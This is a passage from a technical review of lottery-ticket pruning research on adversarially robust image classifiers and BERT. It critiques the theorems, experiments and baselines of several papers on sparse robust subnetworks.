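$$L_k \le \|w_c - w_k\|_q \prod_j \|W_j\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1, \quad q \in \{1, 2\}.$$

The $W_j$ are the weight matrices of the earlier layers, and $w_c$ and $w_k$ are the last-layer weights for the two classes. Since $q$ is 1 or 2, $p$ must be infinity or 2. Wang and colleagues nevertheless set $p = 0$, which turns each norm into a count of nonzero weights, and read the bound as a link between robustness and the number of weights kept. (Their sentence says that more nonzero weights mean more robustness, apparently a slip, since the paper argues the opposite.)

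That step does not follow from the theorem, because no $q$ satisfies the condition when $p = 0$. The number of nonzero weights also cannot bound a Lipschitz constant, because multiplying all the weights by 1,000 leaves that number unchanged but makes the output change at least 1,000 times as fast.

The bound is informative about sparsity at $p = \infty$, the case that matters for L-infinity attacks. If $\|W_j\|_\infty$ is the usual matrix norm, it equals the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron, the same sum that limits how far an attacker can shift a first-layer neuron. Deleting weights cannot raise this norm. At $p = 2$, it can. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41, and deleting the −1 raises it to 1.62.

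Lowering the bound also doesn't necessarily make a network less sensitive. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden ReLU neurons, with input weights of 1 and output weights of 1 and −1. The two neurons cancel, so the output is always zero and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. The bound at $p = 2$ is $\sqrt{2} \cdot \sqrt{2} = 2$. Pruning the output weight of −1 lowers the bound to 1.41, but the output now increases with the input when the input is positive, so the true constant rises to 1.

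The network is guaranteed to withstand perturbations up to the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant $L_k$, so even a real drop in $L_k$ helps only if the margin falls by a smaller proportion. For example, halving all the last-layer weights halves both the margin and $L_k$, leaving the network exactly as robust as before. Wang and colleagues also report pruning experiments on adversarially trained networks, which are better evidence for their view than the theorem is.

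*Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022) proposes a different mechanism. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no permitted perturbation changes the class. These proofs are less precise when an attacker could switch a neuron on or off, because the program has to allow for both cases. The paper finds that pruning can make neurons more stable and the proofs tighter. Pruning can therefore raise certified accuracy partly by making the network easier to analyse, even if its resistance to actual attacks stays the same.

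## Iterative magnitude pruning under adversarial training

The existence theorems cover subnetworks whose weights never change. The robust version of the ordinary lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a sparse subnetwork, trained adversarially from its initial weights, can become as robust as the full network. Ye and colleagues tested this in 2019, and it mostly failed. Other researchers have since found such subnetworks. The results differ largely because the teams pruned different things and compared the results with different baselines.

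### The procedure and its cost

Iterative magnitude pruning alternates between training a network and deleting its smallest weights. In the adversarial version, every training run uses attacked images. Wang and colleagues set it out as follows:

1. Draw random initial weights $\theta_0$ and start with a mask $m$ that keeps all of them.
2. Train the masked network $m \odot \theta_0$ adversarially for a fixed number of epochs.
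3. Delete a share of the weights, choosing those with the smallest absolute values.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in $\theta_0$ and return to step 2.
5. Once the network is sparse enough, train it adversarially from $\theta_0$ one last time.

Resetting the weights to their initial values often fails in larger networks. *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, called rewinding, which resets the weights to the values they had a short way into training.

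The full procedure is very slow. If each round deletes 20 percent of the remaining weights, ten rounds leave $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7 percent, of the original weights and require eleven complete adversarial training runs, including the final one. A training step with a seven-step PGD attack takes almost six times as much computation as an ordinary step, so the whole procedure takes about as much computation as training the dense network 62 times in the ordinary way. Researchers reduce the computation by deleting all the unwanted weights in one round (one-shot pruning) or by training only briefly before each deletion.

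To test whether a ticket's initial weights matter, researchers repeat Frankle and Carbin's control, which keeps the mask but draws new random weights. If the new network does as well as the ticket, the mask is only a good sparse architecture. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in an Adversarial Setting*, Gilles (2020) used another control, which deletes the same number of weights at random. Gilles notes that random deletion also preserves accuracy when 90 percent of the weights remain, so a lightly pruned ticket's accuracy is weak evidence that its mask is better than a random one.

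### Narrow networks with inherited weights

After their smallest MNIST networks collapsed to 11.35 percent accuracy under adversarial training, Ye and colleagues tested whether better initial weights would help. They adversarially trained a wide network, initialized a narrower one with weights inherited from it, and then adversarially trained the narrower one. The table lists the narrower network's robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.3, with widths given as multiples of the smallest network's width.

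| Source of the initial weights | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights | 11.35% | 11.35% | 91.38% | 93.51% |
| Network of width 2 | 11.35% | | | |
| Network of width 4 | 11.35% | 11.35% | | |
| Network of width 8 | 11.35% | 90.19% | 94.66% | |
| Network of width 16 | 11.35% | 11.35% | 91.63% | 95.49% |

Six of the ten networks with inherited weights collapsed. Three of the other four had widths that also train from new random weights, though inheritance raised their robust accuracy by 0.3 to 3.3 points. The fourth, a network of width 2 that inherited from width 8, reached 97.36 percent natural and 90.19 percent robust accuracy, while the same network with new random weights collapsed. This result may have been luck, since inheriting from width 16 did not work. Ye and colleagues concluded that the lottery ticket hypothesis needs more careful study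 in the adversarial setting.

Ye and colleagues shrank whole layers instead of pruning individual weights, so this experiment does not test the hypothesis in its usual form. Their smallest network is dense, with only two filters in its first layer and four in its second, whereas a sparse ticket from a wide network can keep all the filters and delete most of the weights inside them. If training the wide network did not affect which initial weights the narrow one inherited, those weights were another random draw.

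### Why the small networks collapsed

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, say some pruned networks fail to train because they have too little capacity. When they pruned individual weights in a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers, accuracy fell to 11.42 percent at 80 percent sparsity. In the same test on the much larger VGG-16, the ticket trained successfully.

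Wang and colleagues instead blame pruning every layer by the same ratio, which leaves small layers with too few weights. They rank the weights of all layers together, so small layers can keep a larger share of their weights. Gilles offers a third explanation, that Ye and colleagues looked for tickets only at initialization, not slightly later in training.

None of these conditions is necessary for success on MNIST. Cosentino, Zaiter and colleagues (2019), in *robust-sparse-networks*, the code for their paper *The Search for Sparse, Robust Neural Networks*, pruned a fully connected network with 266,200 weights. They ran 20 rounds of 50,000 training steps each and pruned layer by layer, deleting 20 percent of the remaining weights in each hidden layer and 10 percent in the output layer. They reset the surviving weights to their initial values, not to values from later in training. They repeated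 the experiment with new random weights after each round, and again without any reset.

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) report the accuracy of these tickets in *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets*. With 51.3 percent of the weights left, natural accuracy was 98.07 percent and robust accuracy was 60.14 percent. Removing five sixths of those weights, which left 8.7 percent of the original total, lowered natural accuracy to 97.20 percent and robust accuracy by only 2.5 points, to 57.60 percent. Robust accuracy then fell to 48.81 percent with 3.6 percent of the weights left and 38.23 percent with 1.8 percent left.

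The ticket that keeps 3.6 percent of its weights has about 9,600, fewer than the roughly 13,000 in the smallest network of Ye and colleagues, which collapsed. The number of weights alone therefore cannot explain the collapse. The network's shape probably matters too, because the fully connected ticket starts with 300 neurons in its first hidden layer, whereas the narrow network that collapsed passes everything through two filters. But the sparse convolutional network of Li and colleagues shows that keeping the width is not always enough.

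### How sparse the tickets get

Wang and colleagues looked for tickets in larger networks and shortened the search by training for only one epoch before each deletion. Finding the mask takes at most four epochs, compared with 240 for the whole training. They measured robust accuracy with a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Weights deleted | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 |
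|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.40% | 44.68% | 21.13% | 18.86% |
| 30% | 45.54% | 45.58% | 21.72% | 19.16% |
| 60% | 47.99% | 45.56% | 21.54% | 19.12% |
| 80% | 48.19% | 45.16% | 20.80% | 18.93% |
| 90% | 47.36% | 45.15% | 21.27% | 18.89% |
| 95% | 39.35% | 40.10% | | |

The VGG-16 tickets match the dense network's robust accuracy until 90 percent of the weights are pruned. The ResNet-18 tickets stay one to four points below their dense network, and they are less robust at the lightest pruning level than with 80 percent of the weights removed. Part of the drop at the lightest level is a trade-off, since natural accuracy rose from 82.84 to 84.29 percent. On CIFAR-10, both networks lose a lot of robustness when pruning increases from 90 to 95 percent.

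These figures show that sparse networks can train to high robustness, but not that their initial weights matter. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues took a mask from one-shot global pruning of VGG-16 at 60 percent sparsity and trained the resulting subnetwork from new random weights. It reached 45.22 percent robust accuracy, almost the same as the ticket's 45.56 percent, which suggests that a good mask is enough at this sparsity.

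Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse of pruning. After training a VGG-16 ticket with 5 percent of the weights, they put its trained weights back into the dense network, gave the deleted connections random values and trained everything for another 45 epochs. Robust accuracy rose to 47.59 percent, almost three points above the dense network trained from scratch. Sparsity cannot explain the gain, because the final network is dense. They attribute it to weights that lie closer to zero. The result suggests that the dense baseline had room to improve, and that a ticket's half-point lead over it means little.

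Gilles compared ordinary and adversarial training in the same setup and found almost no difference in how many weights the tickets needed. Wang and colleagues think robust tickets need more weights, because theirs lost accuracy beyond 80 percent sparsity, while Frankle and Carbin had reached about 88 percent with ResNet-18 and 92 percent with VGG in ordinary training. But these two teams used different training recipes.

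Gilles trained ResNet-20 and a version eight times as wide on CIFAR-10, pruned them once to the target sparsity, and rewound the weights to epoch 8 of 160. The sparsest subnetworks that matched their full network kept 26 percent of the weights in ResNet-20 and 4 percent in the wide network, both under ordinary training and under adversarial training with four-step and eight-step attacks. With a two-step attack, the sparsest matching subnetwork of the wide network kept 3 percent. Randomly pruned subnetworks stopped matching the full network at much lower sparsity.

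These percentages depend on the size of the parent. The wide network has 64 times as many weights as ResNet-20, so its 4 percent ticket is about 2.6 times the size of the full ResNet-20. A ticket can also match its parent simply because the parent is not very robust, and adversarially trained parents scored around 40 percent under the multi-step attacks.

Gilles also used an unusual attack, with the perturbation limit mistakenly set to 0.1 (25.5/255), three times the standard limit for CIFAR-10. But the attack took $n$ steps of size $\epsilon/n$, so it could move each pixel value at most $\epsilon$ from its random starting point. If it started near one edge of the permitted range, it could not reach the opposite edge. The robust accuracies are therefore not comparable with those in other papers. The comparison between sparse and dense networks is more reliable because both faced the same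 attack, but it rests on only two runs per setting.

### Boosting tickets

Li and colleagues looked for tickets that would speed up adversarial training. They pruned 80 percent of the weights in one shot and found that the learning rate used before pruning affects how quickly the ticket trains. For VGG-16, they trained the dense network with a rate of 0.01, pruned it, reset the weights, and retrained with a rate that rose from 0.01 to 0.1. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, this ticket reached 91.25 percent natural accuracy in 20 epochs, while a ticket found in the usual way reached 88.10 percent. After 100 epochs, both were at about 92 percent. They call the tickets that train faster boosting tickets.

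They attribute the effect to small early steps, which keep the sparse network's weights close to the path the dense network's weights take during training, so the sparse network soon finds the right direction. Consistent with this, boosting tickets ended up with weights much closer to the dense network's than other tickets did. However, very low learning rates reduced final accuracy. Pruning in several rounds gave no visible benefit over one-shot pruning at this sparsity.

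For adversarial training, they found the mask with a single-step attack, which takes little compute, and then trained the ticket with a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. A VGG-16 ticket reached 45.73 percent robust accuracy in a 60-epoch run, compared with 44.78 percent for the dense network after 100 epochs. Its natural accuracy was slightly lower, at 76.48 percent compared with 77.21 percent. Their main test used WideResNet-34-10, where the ticket kept about 9.2 million of the network's 46 million weights.

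| | Dense network | Ticket, 40 epochs | Ticket, 70 epochs | Ticket, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 86.21% | 87.72% | 87.85% | 87.35% |
| Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | 50.07% | 50.37% | 50.48% | 49.92% |
| Robust accuracy, PGD-100 | 49.32% | 49.28% | 49.58% | 49.11% |
| Total time, including pruning | 37.4 hours | 19.3 hours | 30.6 hours | 42.4 hours |

The differences in robust accuracy are within sampling error, so the tickets and the dense network are about equally robust. They also scored within half a percentage point of each other under the Carlini-Wagner attack, another gradient-based method. Adversarial examples made using one of these networks were less effective against the others, which classified 54 to 59 percent of them correctly.

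The 40-epoch ticket trained in 48 percent less time than the dense network, though Li and colleagues report 49 percent. All of the saving comes from training for fewer epochs. Each epoch took about 1,350 seconds for the ticket and almost the same for the dense network, because the hardware did not skip the zeroed weights.

The comparison leaves out a dense WideResNet trained on the same 40-epoch schedule. The ticket trained for 100 epochs was slightly less robust than the one trained for 40. If the dense network would also have done well on the shorter schedule, part of the saving comes from training for fewer epochs rather than from pruning.

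### A useful mask from a network that is not robust

The dense VGG-16 that supplied the mask had 89 percent accuracy under the single-step attack used in its training, but only 0.4 percent under PGD-20, a failure that Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Yet its ticket, retrained with PGD, became about as robust as a ticket whose mask came from a PGD-trained network. Both tickets did better than the same masks with new random weights.

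Unlike the mask of a robust scratch ticket, this mask only determines where training starts and which connections it can use. The weights become robust during that training. A mask from a fragile network can still carry useful information, such as which connections help to recognize objects and how many weights each layer needs. Zhou and colleagues' masks from ordinary training also carried such information.

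Li and colleagues use the result to argue that a ticket does not simply inherit knowledge from the dense network, because the dense network had almost no robustness against PGD. This argument covers robustness, but the ticket may still inherit ordinary features that make robust features easier to learn.

It is unclear how much of the benefit depends on exactly which weights the mask deletes. In ordinary training, shuffling the mask also makes Frankle and Carbin's tickets worse. Li and colleagues redrew the weights but did not shuffle the mask, so they cannot separate the effect of which weights are kept from the effect of how many each layer keeps. This matters in practice because a formula could set the number per layer without any dense training.

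### Choosing the mask before training

Shi and colleagues avoid training the dense network altogether. They look for a mask that will make the sparse network go through adversarial training in the same way as the dense one. Their starting point is that a gradient step on one image also changes the network's output on others. For squared loss, with $N$ clean training images $X$, labels $Y$, attacked images $\tilde X_t$ at time $t$, and learning rate $\eta$, the outputs $f_t$ change as

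$$\frac{df_t(X)}{dt} = -\frac{\eta}{N}\,\Theta_t(X,\tilde X_t)\,\big(f_t(\tilde X_t)-Y\big), \qquad \Theta_t(X,\tilde X_t) = \nabla_\theta f_t(X)\,\nabla_\theta f_t(\tilde X_t)^{T}.$$

The term in brackets is the current error on the attacked images. The matrix $\Theta_t$, the mixed tangent kernel, measures how far correcting the error on each attacked image moves the output on each clean image. If two networks have the same kernel and the same outputs on attacked images, they start training in the same way. Shi and colleagues therefore choose the mask that minimizes

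$$\frac{1}{N}\big\|f_{\theta_0}(\tilde X_0)-f^s_{m\odot\theta_0}(\tilde X^s_0)\big\|^2 + \frac{\gamma^2}{N^2}\big\|\Theta_0(X,\tilde X_0)-\Theta^s_0(X,\tilde X^s_0)\big\|_F^2,$$

where $s$ marks the sparse network and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. The search trains a copy of the weights on this objective and regularly updates the mask to keep the largest ones. It then discards the copy, applies the mask to the original initial weights, and trains the sparse network adversarially.

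They also prove a bound on how far the two networks can drift apart. If the smallest value of the objective is $\alpha^2$, then throughout training

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_t(x)-f^s_t(x)\|^2 \le 4\,(\alpha+4C\epsilon)^2.$$

Here $C$ is an upper bound on the slope of either network's output with respect to the image. The theorem assumes wide, fully connected networks with the same number of neurons in every layer.

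The theorem does not prove that robust winning tickets exist, although Shi and colleagues present it as a proof. The bound is useful only if $\alpha$ is small, and the theorem does not show that any sparse mask makes it small. Even with $\alpha = 0$, the bound allows the outputs to differ by a root mean square of up to $8C\epsilon$. To first order, an attacker can change an output by at most $C\epsilon$, so a sparse network could satisfy the bound and still not be robust. This problem does not arise in ordinary training, where $\epsilon = 0$.

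The experiments are more convincing. On MNIST, a convolutional network with 3 percent of its weights reached 98 percent natural and 96 percent robust accuracy, close to the dense network. With 1 percent of its weights, it was more robust than a randomly pruned network with 3 percent. In a fully connected MNIST network, robust accuracy fell from 91.21 to 78.66 percent as pruning reduced the remaining weights from 51.3 to 1.8 percent.

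Shi and colleagues compare that last figure with Cosentino and colleagues' 38.23 percent and claim a lead of 40 points. Much of the lead probably comes from the training recipe. Cosentino and colleagues trained on an even mix of clean and attacked images, which favours natural accuracy, and their ticket had higher natural accuracy (92.67 percent compared with 87.69). The gap was also already 31 points with half the weights left, before sparsity could have reduced robustness much.

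Computing the kernel is too slow for large networks, so for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 they used only its diagonal. Robust accuracy was 46.68 percent with 10 percent of the weights and 45.87 percent with 5 percent. Their comparison with the tickets of Wang and colleagues swaps the two baseline figures. With the correct figures of 45.15 and 40.10 percent, their method leads by 1.5 points with 10 percent of the weights and by 5.8 points with 5 percent, so it helps most where iterative pruning starts to fail.

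### Why magnitude pruning finds tickets

In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021), Maene, Li and Moens argue that an ordinary ticket works because it retrains to a solution similar to the one the pruned network had already found, not simply because it was a lucky draw. They measured the angle between the weights after successive pruning rounds of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. With batches of 128 images, the solutions were almost at right angles, as they would be for unrelated networks, and the tickets did no better than the control with new random weights. With batches of 1,024 or more, training was less noisy, the angles became small, and winning tickets appeared.

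To test whether the similarity causes the success, they added a term to the loss that pushes the weights away from all earlier solutions. The tickets then lost their advantage, while the control was unaffected. Reversing the term's sign pulled the weights towards earlier solutions and produced tickets even with small batches.

None of these experiments used adversarial images, but their results fit Li and colleagues' findings. A low learning rate, which also makes training less noisy, gave tickets that stayed close to the dense network and trained quickly. The mask from the fragile VGG-16 is harder to reconcile with this account, because a ticket that returned to the old solution would have been just as fragile. The new solution must differ enough to resist PGD, although it may still share much with the old one. Measuring the angle between the two solutions would show how much they share.

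Maene and colleagues conclude that tickets from iterative pruning are not evidence that sparse networks can train well without first training a dense network, and they see no clear advantage in resetting the weights over ordinary iterative pruning. The results of Li and colleagues soften this conclusion for robust tickets, because the dense training can use an attack that needs much less compute than the one in the final training. Shi and colleagues go further by using the dense network only at initialization. Maene and colleagues acknowledge that tickets found by other methods may not depend on an earlier solution.

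Later work has focused on why pruning should be done in rounds. Saleem and colleagues studied ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and found a barrier of higher loss between the solutions of successive rounds. The sparser solutions generalize well but occupy a very small volume of weight space, so gradient descent is unlikely to reach them until pruning has removed the other directions. They also cite earlier findings that iterative pruning always beats one-shot pruning. Li and colleagues found no such difference, perhaps because they removed only 80 percent of the weights from large networks.

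Longer training and the regularizing effect of having fewer weights may also explain why some tickets slightly outperform their dense parents, according to work that Saleem and colleagues cite. Ye and colleagues make a similar suggestion for adversarial training, which overfits more than ordinary training and so can benefit more from sparsity.

### Trained tickets compared with untrained ones

Fu and colleagues report 51.39 percent robust accuracy at 90 percent sparsity for one of their robust scratch tickets, which are subnetworks with random weights. They compare it with a subnetwork with trained weights from Li and colleagues, which reached 50.48 percent at 80 percent sparsity. On these figures, the subnetwork with random weights is both sparser and more robust.

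The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the teams used different networks and recipes. Li and colleagues pruned WideResNet-34-10, while Fu and colleagues searched ResNet-18 and WideResNet-32. The lead is only 0.9 points. Li and colleagues chose 80 percent to speed up training and did not look for the sparsest ticket that still matched the dense network, so their figure is not an upper limit for trained tickets.

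The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 allow a fairer comparison because both kinds of ticket exist at 80 percent sparsity. Wang and colleagues' trained ticket was 1.21 points below its dense network in robust accuracy and 1.43 points below in natural accuracy. Both gaps are about one point smaller than those of Fu and colleagues' scratch ticket, but that difference is small enough that training recipes or chance could explain it.

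## Subnetworks drawn from trained networks, and what weight training adds

Fu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of what weight training adds. They applied the same adversarial mask search, with the weights frozen, to three versions of each network: one with random weights, one trained on clean images and one trained adversarially. They called a subnetwork from either trained version a robust trained ticket.

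### Three starting points for the same search

The tests used ResNet-18 and WideResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with PGD-20 at 8/255 as the attack. In every test, adversarially trained weights gave the most robust subnetworks, followed by random weights and then weights trained on clean images.

The adversarially trained networks had an advantage because they were robust before the search began. The dense ResNet-18 already had 50.19 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a mask only had to preserve it. The naturally trained networks started with almost no robust accuracy, and deleting weights raised it to a decent level. Random networks could not classify anything before the search, but they contained more robust subnetworks than the naturally trained networks did. On ResNet-18, this gap widened when Fu and colleagues raised the perturbation limit to 12/255 and 16/255.

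To explain why natural training hurts, Fu and colleagues added random noise of size $\epsilon$ to clean images and measured how far the noise moved the features in the last convolutional layer of a dense ResNet-18. The features moved a lot with naturally trained weights and little with adversarially trained ones. Fu and colleagues infer that naturally trained weights are a poor source of robust subnetworks because they are highly sensitive to small changes in the input.

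The explanation is plausible, but random noise is a weak substitute for an attack. If a first-layer neuron has 27 weights of size $c$, an attacker who can change each pixel value by $\epsilon$ can shift the neuron's total input by $27\epsilon c$. Random changes of the same size typically shift it by only $\sqrt{27}\,\epsilon c$, or about $5.2\,\epsilon c$. A network can therefore withstand noise and still have adversarial examples. Also, the measurement describes dense networks, whereas the search deletes most of the weights and could delete the most sensitive ones first.

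The sizes of the weights may matter too. The random networks used signed Kaiming constants, which had produced more robust scratch tickets than any other distribution. Ordinary training makes the weights unequal in size, so a naturally trained network loses that advantage. Repeating the comparison with normally distributed random weights would show how much of the gap comes from this difference in weight sizes.

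### Robust subnetworks inside networks that are not robust

Sehwag and colleagues found their robust subnetwork in a naturally trained network as part of a larger experiment. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 in three ways, then searched each trained network for three masks that deleted half of the weights and left the rest unchanged: one with high natural accuracy, one with high robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, and one with high certified accuracy at 2/255. The certificates came from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from the votes.

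| Training of the dense network | Natural accuracy of the first mask | Robust accuracy of the second | Certified accuracy of the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.0% | 43.5% | 53.0% |
| Adversarial training | 94.1% | 51.4% | 63.6% |
| Randomized smoothing | 93.7% | 48.8% | 60.7% |

Before pruning, the naturally trained network had 0 percent robust accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 51.9 percent, so pruning alone recovered most of the difference. Pruning also raised the adversarially trained network's natural accuracy, from 82.7 percent to 94.1 percent in one subnetwork. Its best subnetwork for certified accuracy beat the dense network trained for that purpose, which had 61.1 percent.

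These masks kept half of the weights, the ratio at which a mask can hold the most information, so the results do not show what a much sparser mask could do. The results agree with Fu and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained weights are better than naturally trained ones. Their more surprising finding, that random weights beat naturally trained ones, cannot be checked here because the table has no row for random weights.

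Sehwag and colleagues set each weight's starting score in proportion to the weight, because random starting scores had worked poorly in trained networks. A search that starts from random scores, as edge-popup normally does, may therefore underestimate how robust the subnetworks in a naturally trained network can be.

### Training the weights of a scratch ticket

Fu and colleagues also trained the weights of robust scratch tickets adversarially. They kept each ticket's mask and started the remaining weights from either their original random values or newly drawn ones.

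With 1 to 20 percent of the weights remaining, tickets that kept their inherited values mostly had the highest robust accuracy. These trained tickets scored between 0.22 points lower and 3.52 points higher than the untrained ones. With 5 to 20 percent remaining, tickets with newly drawn weights did no better than the untrained tickets, even after full adversarial training. They did better in WideResNet-32 at 1 percent, where too few weights remain for selection among random values to work well, but training can still adjust those weights.

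On this evidence, choosing which weights to keep achieves about as much as adjusting their values within the same sparse structure. Fu and colleagues conclude that a network's robustness depends largely on where its weights are located, and cite earlier work which found that most of the information training encodes is in those locations.

However, the locations of the surviving weights are not enough, because newly drawn weights trained less well than the inherited ones. With signed constants, a new draw flips the sign of about half the surviving weights, many of which the search had kept for their sign. The search result is better described as a pattern of zeros, positive weights and negative weights. The exact sizes matter less, because training them adds at most 3.5 points in this range.

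Fu and colleagues call the advantage of the inherited weights another lottery ticket phenomenon, in which the subnetwork starts from a better initialization. But some advantage is expected, because the search had already used labels and attacks to select the mask for those exact weights.

The order of adversarial training and mask search also matters. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, training the dense network adversarially and then searching for a mask gave more robust subnetworks than finding the mask first and then training the sparse network. Both routes include one round of adversarial weight training and one mask search. Fu and colleagues conclude that surplus weights during adversarial training are necessary for decent robustness. That is too strong, because their own untrained tickets were nearly as robust as the dense ResNet-18. But the comparison suggests that robust weights are easier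 to learn while the network is still dense, as Ye and colleagues found with small networks on MNIST.

### One network for several tasks

When one network has to serve several tasks with a different mask for each, random weights have an advantage over adversarially trained weights, because they are not specialized for the data from any one task.

To measure the effect of this specialization, Fu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a random one, and searched the frozen network for a CIFAR-100 mask. At every fraction of remaining weights tested, this subnetwork was less robust than a CIFAR-100 ticket from a random network. The gap was 1.68 points with 5 percent of the weights remaining. When the second task was SVHN, a data set of house-number photographs, tickets from the random network were more robust by up to 2.75 points. They were also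 more robust when the trained network had been trained on SVHN and the new task was CIFAR-10.

Ten masks for one random ResNet-18, one per task and each keeping 5 percent of the weights, would take about 4 MB in total, plus a seed for the weights. Ten separately trained tickets of the same sparsity would need about 26 MB, because each also stores about 560,000 trained values. The separately trained tickets would be more robust, since adversarial training on the target task gave the best subnetworks.

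The networks in this comparison were trained on a single small data set. ImageNet has far more varied images, so weights pretrained on it might suit new tasks better. In *Robust Tickets Can Transfer Better*, Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) learned CIFAR masks for frozen ImageNet networks. The masked networks had higher natural accuracy when the pretraining was adversarial than when it used clean images. The paper did not include a comparison with random weights, so it remains open whether ImageNet pretraining would overturn the earlier result.

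### Tickets from pretrained image networks

Researchers more often fine-tune a pretrained subnetwork's weights on the new task. *Robust Tickets Can Transfer Better* also found higher natural accuracy after adversarial pretraining in this setting. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 1.95 points for a ResNet-50 with 70 percent of its weights removed and 2.38 points for a ResNet-18 with 99 percent removed. When only a new final classifier was trained, the ResNet-50's advantage exceeded 11.75 points at up to 92 percent sparsity. These comparisons somewhat favour adversarial pretraining, because the experiments used the attack strength that worked best for each task. With iterative pruning, adversarial pretraining gave lower accuracy for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 at more than 95 percent sparsity.

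In *Data-Efficient Double-Win Lottery Tickets from Robust Pre-training*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) defined a double-win ticket as a subnetwork of a pretrained network that matches the full network in natural accuracy after ordinary training on a new task, and in both natural and robust accuracy after adversarial training on it. They used iterative magnitude pruning on an ImageNet ResNet-50, resetting the surviving weights to their pretrained values after each round. They then trained all surviving weights on each new task, with PGD-10 for adversarial training and PGD-20 for testing, both at 8/255.

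The table gives the highest sparsity at which a subnetwork matched its dense parent on all three measures, to within one standard deviation. Fast adversarial pretraining uses a single attack step.

| Pretraining on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.26% | 73.79% | 0% |
| Fast adversarial | 89.26% | 79.03% | 79.03% |
| Adversarial | 91.41% | 83.22% | 96.48% |

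Randomly pruned subnetworks of the adversarially pretrained network stopped matching it at 20 percent sparsity on CIFAR-10 and did not match it at any sparsity on CIFAR-100, so it evidently matters which weights are kept. But it made no difference whether Chen and colleagues retrained on clean or attacked ImageNet images between pruning rounds. Li and colleagues had similarly found that a mask can come from a network that does not resist PGD, as long as the final training is adversarial.

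A ticket only has to match the dense network it was drawn from, so a weak dense network makes the test easier. On CIFAR-10, the dense ResNet-50 with adversarial pretraining reached 47.11 percent robust accuracy, while its subnetwork at 89.26 percent sparsity reached 56.00 percent. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a smaller dense network, ResNet-18, reached 50.19 percent without pretraining, under an attack with the same number of steps and the same perturbation limit. The dense ResNet-50 had probably overfitted, and part of the ticket's nine-point lead may come from having fewer weights, which limits overfitting.

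When training data is scarce, the benefit of sparsity also depends heavily on the parent network and is not consistently large. With 10 percent or 1 percent of the training images, tickets from the adversarially pretrained network beat their dense parent by up to 8.97 points in robust accuracy. After fast adversarial pretraining, the lead was at most 0.79 points.

Chen and colleagues also compared the masks from the three kinds of pretraining. At 73.79 percent sparsity, two masks shared less than 20 percent of the weights that at least one of them kept. Two random masks of that sparsity would share about 15 percent, so the masks overlapped little more than they would by chance. Good tickets apparently do not all need the same set of connections.

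### Robust tickets in language models

Attacks on text replace or misspell words instead of changing pixel values. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022) used three such attacks in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*. TextFooler swaps important words for synonyms, BERT-Attack uses a language model to generate replacements, and TextBugger also introduces misspellings. None of them tries every possible rewrite, so some texts that survive an attack may still have an adversarial version.

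They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, on a classification task. Next, they froze the weights and learned a mask for 20 epochs while attacking the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. They then reset the surviving weights to their pretrained values and fine-tuned them on clean text. Because the finished model's weights were never trained on an attack, any gain in robustness had to come from the mask.

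The gain was large on film reviews from IMDB and smaller on news articles from AG News. The third data set, SST-2, contains single sentences from film reviews. The table lists accuracy under TextFooler.

| Model | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Full BERT, InfoBERT defence | 32.4% | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| Ordinary winning ticket | 7.2% | 11.0% | 4.1% |
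| Random mask | 7.4% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Robust ticket | 55.6% | 28.5% | 26.7% |
| Robust ticket's search without attacks | 5.4% | 8.8% | 3.5% |

The robust tickets' natural accuracy stayed within about one point of full BERT's. The search deleted only 20 percent of the weights for IMDB, 40 percent for AG News and 30 percent for SST-2. Zheng and colleagues tried sparsities from 10 to 90 percent and reported the most robust result, which biases the robustness figures upward.

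Zheng and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of the mask from that of the weights. With the same mask but new random weights, accuracy under attack fell to between 0.2 and 2.1 percent. This shows that the tickets need pretraining, but not that they need their exact weights, because new random weights discard everything BERT had learned about language. In a second test, they used the full network but gave random values to the weights that the mask would have deleted. Its accuracy under attack was 13.4 percent on IMDB, 21.8 percent on AG News and 15.7 percent on SST-2, higher than ordinary BERT's on all three. They conclude that some pretrained weights contribute little to natural accuracy and harm robustness.

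### Finding the mask early

Learning a mask for 20 epochs takes much longer than fine-tuning BERT. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) found that the selection of which parts of the network to keep stabilizes long before the weights do, typically after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs of adversarial training. They removed whole attention heads, which relate words to one another, and whole neurons in the feed-forward layers.

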